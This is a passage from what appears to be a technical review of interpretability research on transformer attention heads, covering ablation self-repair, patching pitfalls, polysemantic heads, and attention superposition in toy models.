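Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they removed single heads. They used a million tokens of ordinary training text for most models and defined

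$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{head}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta DE_{head}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed positive self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most.

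Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP layer. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{head}$$

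Suppose the correct token's score was 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.21, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

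They also found neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last MLP layer often made up for 10% or more of one head's direct effect. But the neurons that did this varied with the text. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

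The amount of self-repair varies from token to token, so a fixed percentage can't correct for it. Self-repair sometimes exceeds the original effect, so that removing a helpful head improves the prediction. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is less of a problem for finding circuits, because researchers only need to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. Heads near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda also report, though only anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

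They recommend path patching or holding the normalization fixed during an ablation. Researchers can also hold later heads fixed, as Tan and colleagues did, but this instead measures what the head contributes when nothing can compensate for its absence. Reporting this measurement alongside the ordinary ablation result is useful because a large gap between the two is evidence of repair.

### What replaces a removed head

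The usual replacements for a head's output remove different things. Zeroing removes everything the head writes, including any part that is the same on every input. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset keeps this constant part and removes only what varies across that dataset. Resampling, which takes the head's output from another input, also keeps the constant part but adds information about that other input.

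Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate the difference between resampling and zeroing on a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know because a program wrote its weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head needs only the position of each token directly from the input embeddings. Resampling this connection changes nothing, because positions are the same in every text, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zeroing it destroys the position information and makes it look essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model because they used resampling while the supposedly correct circuit assumed zeroing. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit that resampling requires.

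Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit on its own favored the right name 87% as strongly as the full model did. Miller and colleagues found that this score depends on how the test is run. It was lower when they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with outputs from other prompts instead of with averages. The original test also ablated the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them, and leaving those heads intact at every position lowered the score too. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

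A circuit's score even depended on whether researchers averaged across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so their method gives 98%. Taking a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so a good average can hide many sentences on which the circuit doesn't match the model.

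What replaces a head's output also matters when only one head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a model with 160 million parameters, on the tokens where that head mattered most. The divisor in the final normalization shrank on 91% of those tokens under resampling, 99% under averaging and 100% under zeroing. For another head, in the last layer, zeroing could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been increasing that score.

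No single replacement for a head's output is right for every purpose. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing it with zero if the explanation should include how the model decides to output a name at all, and with an average if it only needs to explain which name. A researcher who wants to call a head important without specifying the purpose should check that the result holds under more than one kind of ablation.

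### Heads that score high on two tests

An ablation can also make one kind of head appear responsible for an effect that another kind produces. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, but copying alone can't complete a prompt that gives "hot: cold", "big: small" and then "tall:", because the answer, "short", doesn't appear earlier in the prompt.

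*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offers another mechanism. Certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector, which in this case would stand for something like "give the opposite". Adding the vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. In the model GPT-J, the heads with the strongest effect attended mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But some of them failed the standard induction test because they didn't show the same pattern on repeated random tokens.

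Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- **Induction score:** how much the head attends, on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens, to the token that followed the current one last time.
- **Function-vector score:** how much the head's average output on a task raises the probability of the right answer, when they insert it into a prompt whose example answers they have shuffled.

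The top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A researcher who removes heads in order of induction score will therefore soon remove function-vector heads too.

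In Yin and Steinhardt's first experiments, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. They then repeated the ablations "with exclusion", removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop.

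Exclusion leaves heads that do both jobs out of both tests, so the tests measure only what each group contributes beyond the other. The two-head example also suggests that function-vector heads might cover for missing induction heads. If so, removing the induction heads would reduce performance little even if the model normally used them. Induction heads can't fully cover for missing function-vector heads, since removing function-vector heads did reduce performance.

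Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between an early and a late token, so the result doesn't simply refute theirs. On their measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three further models, and its results by token position suggest why. After the early tokens, the damage stayed roughly level when function-vector heads were removed but kept growing when induction heads were removed. Taking the difference in loss between an early and a late token cancels any damage that is equal at both, leaving the damage that grows between them.

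### Patching a single direction

Researchers who suspect that a whole component is too coarse a unit sometimes patch only one direction in its activations. If $a$ is the component's activation on the current input, $a'$ its activation on another, and $v$ a direction of length one, the patched activation is

$$a + \langle a' - a,\, v \rangle\, v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can create a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that outputs its input. Given $x$, it computes three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant because it is always zero.

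Suppose we take the input 1 and patch in the value from the input 5, along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. The output changes because the patch moves half of the difference in the first number, which the network ignores, into the dormant second number. This can make it look as if the network stores its input along $v$.

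Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used a search method that adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect. The goal was to make the model choose the wrong name in IOI sentences, by swapping the information about which name came first. They looked in the MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, which had contributed little in the original circuit study, and in the residual stream just after it:

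| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a far larger effect than patching the entire layer, which is suspicious. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend removing the part of a direction that lies in those dimensions and patching again. If the effect mostly disappears, as it did here, the patch probably activated a dormant pathway.

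In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check can reject good explanations too. They apply it to the third hidden number in the small network, the direction Makelov and colleagues had called faithful. Removing the ineffective part of that direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, but it also leaves the direction shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so we can't tell from the small network whether the check works.

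Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They consider a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can shrink by half without changing a single answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. The two groups disagree about whether to call this an "illusion", but their measurements are consistent. Both find strong information about name position in the residual stream after this layer, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP activations carry hardly any.

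Wu and colleagues also advise learning a direction from many examples and testing it on new ones. The problem should be less severe for attention heads than for MLP layers. A GPT-2 head maps a 64-dimensional value vector to a 768-dimensional output, so its output matrix need not discard any direction, although later layers may not use everything the head writes.

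## Does one head do one job?

Researchers usually identify a head by studying one task and name it after that task. If the head also does something else on other text, the name is incomplete, and ablating the head disrupts all its functions. As Kadem and Zheng point out, the ablation then shows that the head is important but not which function makes it important. Researchers call a head with several unrelated functions polysemantic and a head with only one monosemantic.

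Finding out what else a head does requires studying it on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues at Anthropic built HeadVis for this purpose. It shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and which features account for its attention and output. They applied it to heads in the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5, including two that earlier studies had described on narrow tasks.

### Three jobs in one head

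One of these heads, in an early layer, helps the model keep track of line width. At a line break it attends to the previous line break and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes how long the line is. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw it do two more things:

- **Years:** the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
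- **Split words:** the tokenizer also splits long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head often attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

Together with line breaks, these two behaviors cover most of the examples they looked at.

Years, words and line breaks look unrelated to a person, but the head might turn them into similar queries and keys, in which case handling all three would be one job. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its output was largest. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviors formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. PCA alone isn't conclusive, because the directions with the most variation may have little effect on where the head attends. But the clusters agree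 with the attention patterns, and Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

Even the year behavior is hard to describe exactly. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, and they give no reason for this limit. The attention patterns and the features involved had both suggested that the head joins the halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. That description is wrong for 13 of the thousand years, and browsing examples did not reveal the error.

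They picked this head because its behaviors separate cleanly, so it is weak evidence of how common such heads are or how easily researchers can separate their behaviors.

### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe heads that move one step along a sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "2" to "3". They identify these heads from the weights. For a token $t$, they calculate

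$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

where $W_E$ gives the token's embedding, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer and $W_U$ converts the result into scores for output tokens. They do this for numbers, days, months, letters and four other kinds of sequence. A head counts as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, the next item scores higher than any other item in the sequence. Models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, from three different families, contain such heads.

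Gould and colleagues then examined the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of its training data. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and recorded where the predictions got worse. Taking the next step in a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. About a third came from three other behaviors:

- **Acronyms:** the head attends to a word such as "Defense" when the next token is an acronym ending in its first letter, such as "OSD".
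- **Copying:** it promotes a token that has already occurred.
- **Greater than:** it promotes an item further along a sequence, such as "third" after "first".

The remaining 28.7% fitted none of these descriptions.

The head's four behaviors may not come from four separate mechanisms. Its OV circuit favors all later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so the "greater than" behavior may be a by-product of the successor behavior. The acronym behavior is harder to explain this way, because finding a word's first letter has nothing to do with order. Gould and colleagues consider the combination of sequences and acronyms the cleanest case of polysemanticity found until then in a component of a large language model. They also note that the two jobs can arise at the same point in a text, since "the First Limited Corporation" might be followed by either "Second" or "FLC".

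### What the 90% figure measures

In the broadest survey of single heads, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic.

For each attention layer, they trained an SAE on the outputs of all its heads, joined end to end. Each feature direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ therefore has one block of numbers per head. They used the length of head $k$'s block, $\mathbf{d}_{i,k}$, to estimate that head's share of the feature:

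$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, an annotator looked at the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether they were related:

| The head's top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| In two clear groups | 4 |
| More varied | 118 |

The 90% figure covers the 130 of 144 heads outside the top row, so it shows how many heads appear to have more than one role. It would fall to 85% if the eight heads with minor exceptions counted as having a single role.

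*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also cites the survey, but for a different claim, that attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2 failed. But a head is counted in that 90% when its features don't belong together, even if each one is easy to describe. Kissane and colleagues could interpret about 80% of the features in random samples from every layer.

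*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses a head's weights to find which tokens the head maps to each other, such as "water" to "Water", and then has GPT-4o describe any pattern in these mappings. GPT-4o described a pattern for 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and for 20–60% in the early and last layers. When people checked its answers, it was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed. These results give a very different impression from the survey of how many heads people can interpret, but the two are compatible because a head with one describable pattern may have other functions too.

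Kissane and colleagues call their 90% a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second role, while a head with ten related features might have an unrelated eleventh. But the figure could also be too high, because an SAE can learn a misleading feature and the annotator has to decide how broad a role can be. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of a text and promote words related to it. The annotator marked the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, although Kissane and colleagues concede that it could be a general "context" head.

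They checked one head without relying on the SAE. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking strings in web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss on both tasks. This is good evidence that the head has two roles, but they did not repeat the test for the other 129 heads.

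The survey also found a difference between two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. The features of 5.1 mostly involved matches of at least two tokens. Kissane and colleagues took real examples of such matches and changed a token so that only the last token still matched. The average attention of 5.1 to the token after the match fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still had an average of 0.43. The label "induction head" is accurate for both heads, but it is too broad to predict when each one acts.

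Many heads in a larger model also seem to do several jobs, judging by their attention alone. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the operation it serves, leaving out attention sinks. For the median head, the most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of its attention. This result depends on the list of operations, because a head with one job that spans several of them would also look like a mixture.

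### Several jobs without superposition

Single neurons are often polysemantic too, and the usual explanation is superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several jobs without superposition because, unlike a neuron, it can write along more than one direction.

Suppose a neuron responds to both years and split words, and writes (1, 1) in either case. This output doesn't distinguish the two, so later layers also need the outputs of other neurons. The information about years is therefore spread over several neurons that also carry other information, which is called superposition.

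Suppose a head writes (1, 0) when it joins the halves of a year and (0, 1) when it joins the pieces of a word. These two jobs are unrelated, but the head's output alone is enough to tell them apart. A later layer that reads only the first number responds to years and not to words.

If a head has more jobs than dimensions, some of their outputs must overlap. The jobs also share one softmax, so if a query matches one earlier token for one job and another token for a different job, attention to one reduces attention to the other. The line-width head should rarely have this problem, because its jobs start from different tokens: the end of a year, the end of a word or a line break.

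A polysemantic head is easier to take apart without superposition, because it should then be possible to replace it with several simpler heads while ignoring the rest of the layer. Luger and colleagues suggest trying this on the line-width head by finding weights for three heads that each do one of its jobs and checking that together they reproduce its output. With superposition, the analysis also has to include the other heads that share those jobs. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether superposition is involved in the line-width head.

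### Splitting a head into directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, look for functions inside heads using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

In an OV circuit, each piece reads how far a vector points along $v_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$, scaled by $\sigma_k$. In a QK circuit, each piece adds one term to the attention score. The directions $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_k$. The QK circuit of a head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces.

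Ahmad and colleagues use this to find the pieces that matter for a task:

1. They decompose the QK and OV matrices of every head and both matrices of every MLP layer, including the bias terms.
2. They give each piece a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. Lowering the mask of an OV or MLP piece replaces part of its contribution with what it would contribute on an altered prompt. In a QK circuit, lowering the mask only weakens the piece.
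3. They leave the model's weights alone and train the masks to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[p \,\|\, p_{\text{masked}}\bigr] + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The KL term keeps the predictions close to those of the full model, and the other term pushes masks toward zero. They tried this on IOI, on choosing a later year to complete a range, and on choosing a pronoun in sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". Exact match is how often the masked model gives the same answer as the full one:

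| Task | Pieces kept | KL divergence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% |

A small part of each matrix is therefore enough to approximate the model's predictions on these tasks. The low exact match for years matters less than it seems, because many later years are valid answers.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined the QK circuit of head 9.6, one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit. They identified separate roles for three pieces:

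- **Piece 1** gives the first token in the text a score 20 to 25 times larger than that of later tokens.
- **Piece 7** separates names from actions. It adds 3.52 on average to the scores of names and subtracts 4.44 from those of words such as "went" and "gave".
- **Piece 28** also favors names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one example, "Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

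They conclude that the head performs several independent computations. But all the pieces contribute to one attention score, and a name mover has to attend to names and not to verbs. Pieces 7 and 28 look more like two parts of that job than two different jobs. The preference for the first token could be an attention sink. These results show that the head has internal structure, which is a weaker claim than saying it has unrelated functions.

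The pronoun task provides more direct evidence that some pieces affect the answer. Several OV pieces write directions that promote either "he" or "she", and their activity depends on the gender of the name. In each prompt, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activity of these pieces with its average for the other gender. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers to "he". Most "she" answers changed only when they also amplified the pieces. Doubling the strength raised the rates to 100% and 67%, and at five times the normal strength both were 100%.

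Nothing guarantees that singular vectors correspond to functions. Suppose a head follows two rules. One reads $a = (1, 0)$ and writes $p = (1, 0)$, and the other reads $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and writes $q = (0, 1)$. Then

$$W = p\,a^\top + q\,b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The stronger of the two SVD pieces, with $\sigma \approx 1.26$, writes along (1, 1), which mixes both outputs equally. The other, with $\sigma \approx 0.63$, writes along (1, −1). Neither piece is one of the rules, because $a$ and $b$ overlap and SVD only produces perpendicular directions. If $a$ and $b$ were perpendicular but the rules were equally strong, the decomposition would not be unique, so SVD might still return a mixture. SVD reliably recovers the rules only if their read directions are perpendicular, their write directions are perpendicular, and they differ in strength.

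*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves that singular vectors line up with features under certain conditions, and it confirms predictions of this theory in toy models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Several features can match at once only if they are nearly perpendicular. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming a match, and that a task may depend on weaker directions or on interactions between them. A large singular value is also a poor guide to whether a piece matters for the task. One piece they list has a value of 22, far above the others, and promotes "her" and "herself", but it is about equally active for both genders, and its mask went almost to zero.

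Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, represent each head as a point in a continuous space, based on its singular vectors, instead of giving it a named type. They argue that a growing list of head types doesn't show how the types are related and doesn't describe polysemantic heads well. In their space, a head can resemble two known types without belonging to either. This approach still assumes that singular vectors capture what a head does.

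### Several narrow jobs or one broad one

How many jobs a head has also depends on how broadly someone describes each job. Head 10.7 seemed to have a special role in suppressing names until McDougall and colleagues showed that this was one case of copy suppression. Luger and colleagues describe a head that, in a poem, attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head matches the vowel sound the way other induction heads match a token, then copies what came next. This isn't ordinary induction, because "gleam" hasn't occurred before, but a description in terms of features covers both cases.

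They reached a similar view of the answer-selection head, which earlier work had found to pick the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The ordinary text that activated it most contained no such questions. The head also acts when the model classifies sentiment and when it follows a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. PCA showed one continuous cloud rather than separate clusters.

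Different features are active in each case, so the head might still have many jobs that follow a common template. Luger and colleagues passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, even though these are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The same test on the line-width head's year behavior found only features about years. The answer-selection head's key weights therefore map several kinds of relevance close together, which is a better reason to say it has one job than our being able to find a phrase that covers them all.

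Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head is monosemantic, but they have examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The description "copies relevant content" would also fit name movers and most induction heads. A broad description can make almost any head look monosemantic if it doesn't specify what the head should not do. The description of copy suppression is also broad, but it predicts which token the head will attend to and which score it will lower.

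Heads that help with many tasks raise the same problem. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied translations that depend on earlier sentences, such as choosing the right gender for a pronoun. They forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as the one that settles the gender, and measured whether the model chose the right translation more often. Some "general-purpose" heads improved accuracy for several pairs of words. These heads might have several functions, or one function that is useful wherever a word depends on context. Redirecting a head's attention also shows what the head can do, which may differ from what it normally does. The attention a head usually gave a pair of words did not reliably predict whether increasing it would help.

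A precise description can have the opposite weakness and cover too little. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends mainly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues noticed that it seemed to prefer items that don't belong together, a pattern they call same-set suppression. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city.

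The head's weights support this description. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for cities elsewhere.

On ordinary text, the pattern is much less clear. Some examples have nothing to do with places, and others involve places from one region with no odd one out. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduces the weight to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gives a median weight of 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original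 weight. The "a" matters because an earlier head attended from it to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote features for Zambia at its position, which a list of the tokens this head attends to would not show.

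## Is one job spread across several heads?

A polysemantic head does several jobs. Several heads may also share a single job, in which case studying any one of them shows only part of how the job is done. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that both happen together. A single attentional feature (one rule for which tokens to attend to and what information to move) would be spread across several heads, and each of those heads would also serve other features.

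Researchers often explain why a model moved some information by looking at what matched between a head's query and key. This method would be unreliable if several heads computed a feature together. He et al. point out that no single head's match would then explain the feature, and part of that match might belong to a different feature.

### Copies, parts and sums

The simplest way for heads to share a job is to duplicate it. The three name movers in the IOI circuit all attend to "Mary" and copy it, so one description covers all three. Some heads are so similar that their weight matrices can be swapped. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) shuffled the QK matrices among induction heads, and the OV matrices among previous-token heads, and the probability of the right predictions fell very little. Duplication complicates ablations, because the remaining heads can do the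 job of a removed one, but it doesn't make any head harder to describe.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) offers a reason why copies might be useful. Adler asks how many pairs of tokens a layer can learn to match when its heads share a fixed total query-key width. Because token embeddings overlap, each match a head learns adds some noise to its other matches. Dividing the same width among more heads leaves fewer matches in each, so the layer can store more in total, even if each token needs to attend to at most one other. Repeating an important match in several heads may reduce the noise further. A layer may therefore benefit from dividing a long list of matches among its heads or duplicating some of them, but in either case each match is still visible in a single head.

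Heads can also each do a different part of a job. Claude Haiku 3.5 uses several heads to decide where to break a line, and Luger and colleagues consider each of them interpretable alone, although the behavior they produce together is complex. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, argues that even induction is easier to understand as features interacting across layers than as the work of isolated heads. Induction always required at least two heads, but if each step makes sense by itself, we can still explain the heads one at a time.

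A job that is visible only in the sum is the real threat to head-by-head analysis. Suppose two heads read the same number from each of three tokens and write along the same direction. The first head's OV circuit multiplies the number by +1 and the second head's by −1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head's attention | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second head's attention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
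| First head's contribution (× +1) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second head's contribution (× −1) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Together, the heads compute 0.4 times the difference between the numbers at tokens 1 and 3. Both heads also attend to token 2, but their contributions from it cancel. If the three numbers are 7, 9 and 5, the first head writes 7.0 and the second writes −6.2, for a total of 0.8. The comparison isn't visible in either attention pattern. Ablating the second head would also be misleading, because the output would rise from 0.8 to 7.0, as if the head's job were to suppress something. A single head with either of these OV circuits couldn't make the comparison, because attention weights are never negative.

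Even this example isn't superposition in the strict sense, because it has two heads and only one job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which finds pieces of a model's weights that span several heads, reserves the term for layers with more computations than heads. The distinction matters in practice because weighted combinations of two heads can isolate two jobs exactly if the heads carry them in different proportions, but they can't separate all of three jobs.

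### Toy models

Researchers first studied attention superposition in toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial tasks. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a pattern such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier token and the current one together predict the next.

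Anthropic trained a model on skip-trigrams that conflict in the same way as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head can't promote both of these without also promoting "keep … in bay". When the data contained more conflicting skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the trained model spread each one over at least two heads. Anthropic took this as a reason to be cautious about studying any single head in isolation.

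At that point nobody knew what algorithm the model was using. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) worked it out for a simpler model with two heads. Applied to the "keep" examples, it goes like this:

- The first head always attends to the current word. At "in" it promotes "mind", and at "at" it promotes "bay", whether or not "keep" has occurred.
- The second head attends to "keep" if it has occurred, and then writes nothing. If "keep" has not occurred, it attends to the current word and writes the exact opposite of what the first head writes.

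After "keep", the first head's prediction therefore stands. Without "keep", the two heads cancel each other out and the model has no preference. Two heads can handle a large number of conflicting skip-trigrams this way with zero loss, so the task never required more heads than the model had. The researchers had thought it did because they were counting skip-trigrams, but the solution amounts to one conditional rule. Models trained on the task don't separate the two roles this cleanly, and each head handles a subset of the skip-trigrams. Still, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right name for what it had found.

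Researchers outside Anthropic then tried a task in which the current token is always the same, which they called OV-coherent. Each sequence contains two signal numbers from 1 to 4 (possibly the same one twice) among irrelevant numbers, and ends in 0. At the 0, the model has to report which of the ten possible pairs occurred. In the two-head model they studied, each head learned a ranking of the signals and attended to the highest-ranked one present. The two rankings were opposites. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the heads do roughly this:

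| | Ranking | Attends to | Must be absent | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 2 | {1,3}, {3,3}, {3,4} |
| Second head | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 1 | {2,4}, {3,4}, {4,4} |

Only {3,4} gets support from both heads. Neither head's output identifies the answer, but their sum does.

The objection is that one head can solve this task if it is at least 4 wide. The head attends equally to every signal number, and each signal adds 2 to the score of every pair that contains it, or 3 to the pair that repeats it. With 3 and 4 in the sequence, {3,4} scores 4, {3,3} and {4,4} score 3, and no other pair scores more than 2. The model's builders had also found this solution on paper. Their two heads were each 5 wide and still learned the opposite rankings, so a model may spread a job over two heads when one would be enough. Two heads of width 1 also solved the task perfectly, and the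 simple one-head solution isn't possible at that width. However, one of the builders later agreed that sharing a job between heads isn't enough to count as superposition.

To get superposition in the strict sense, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave a model five attentional features and only two heads. Each feature $f$ has its own attention pattern $A^f$ and OV circuit $W^f$. The model learns how strongly each feature loads on each head, which gives every feature a pair of numbers, $m_f$. A head's attention pattern is the sum of the five features' patterns, weighted by their loadings, and its OV circuit is the sum of their OV circuits with the same weights. Multiplying this out, the two heads together write

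$$\sum_{f}\sum_{g} (m_f \cdot m_g) \sum_j A^f_{ij}\, W^g x_j$$

Ideally, $m_f \cdot m_g$ would be 1 when $f$ and $g$ are the same feature and 0 otherwise. But at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so five features have to interfere. Information that belongs to one feature then moves along another feature's attention pattern. The trained model arranged the five features in a geometry much like those in earlier toy models of superposition in neurons. This depended on the OV circuits being sparse. When they were dense, there was usually no sign of superposition, probably because most interference terms are zero only when the patterns and OV circuits are mostly zeros.

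This toy model is the clearest case of superposition but also the least like a real attention layer. It receives the five attention patterns as input and can add or subtract them freely, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys through its own softmax.

### Mixing the heads of a language model

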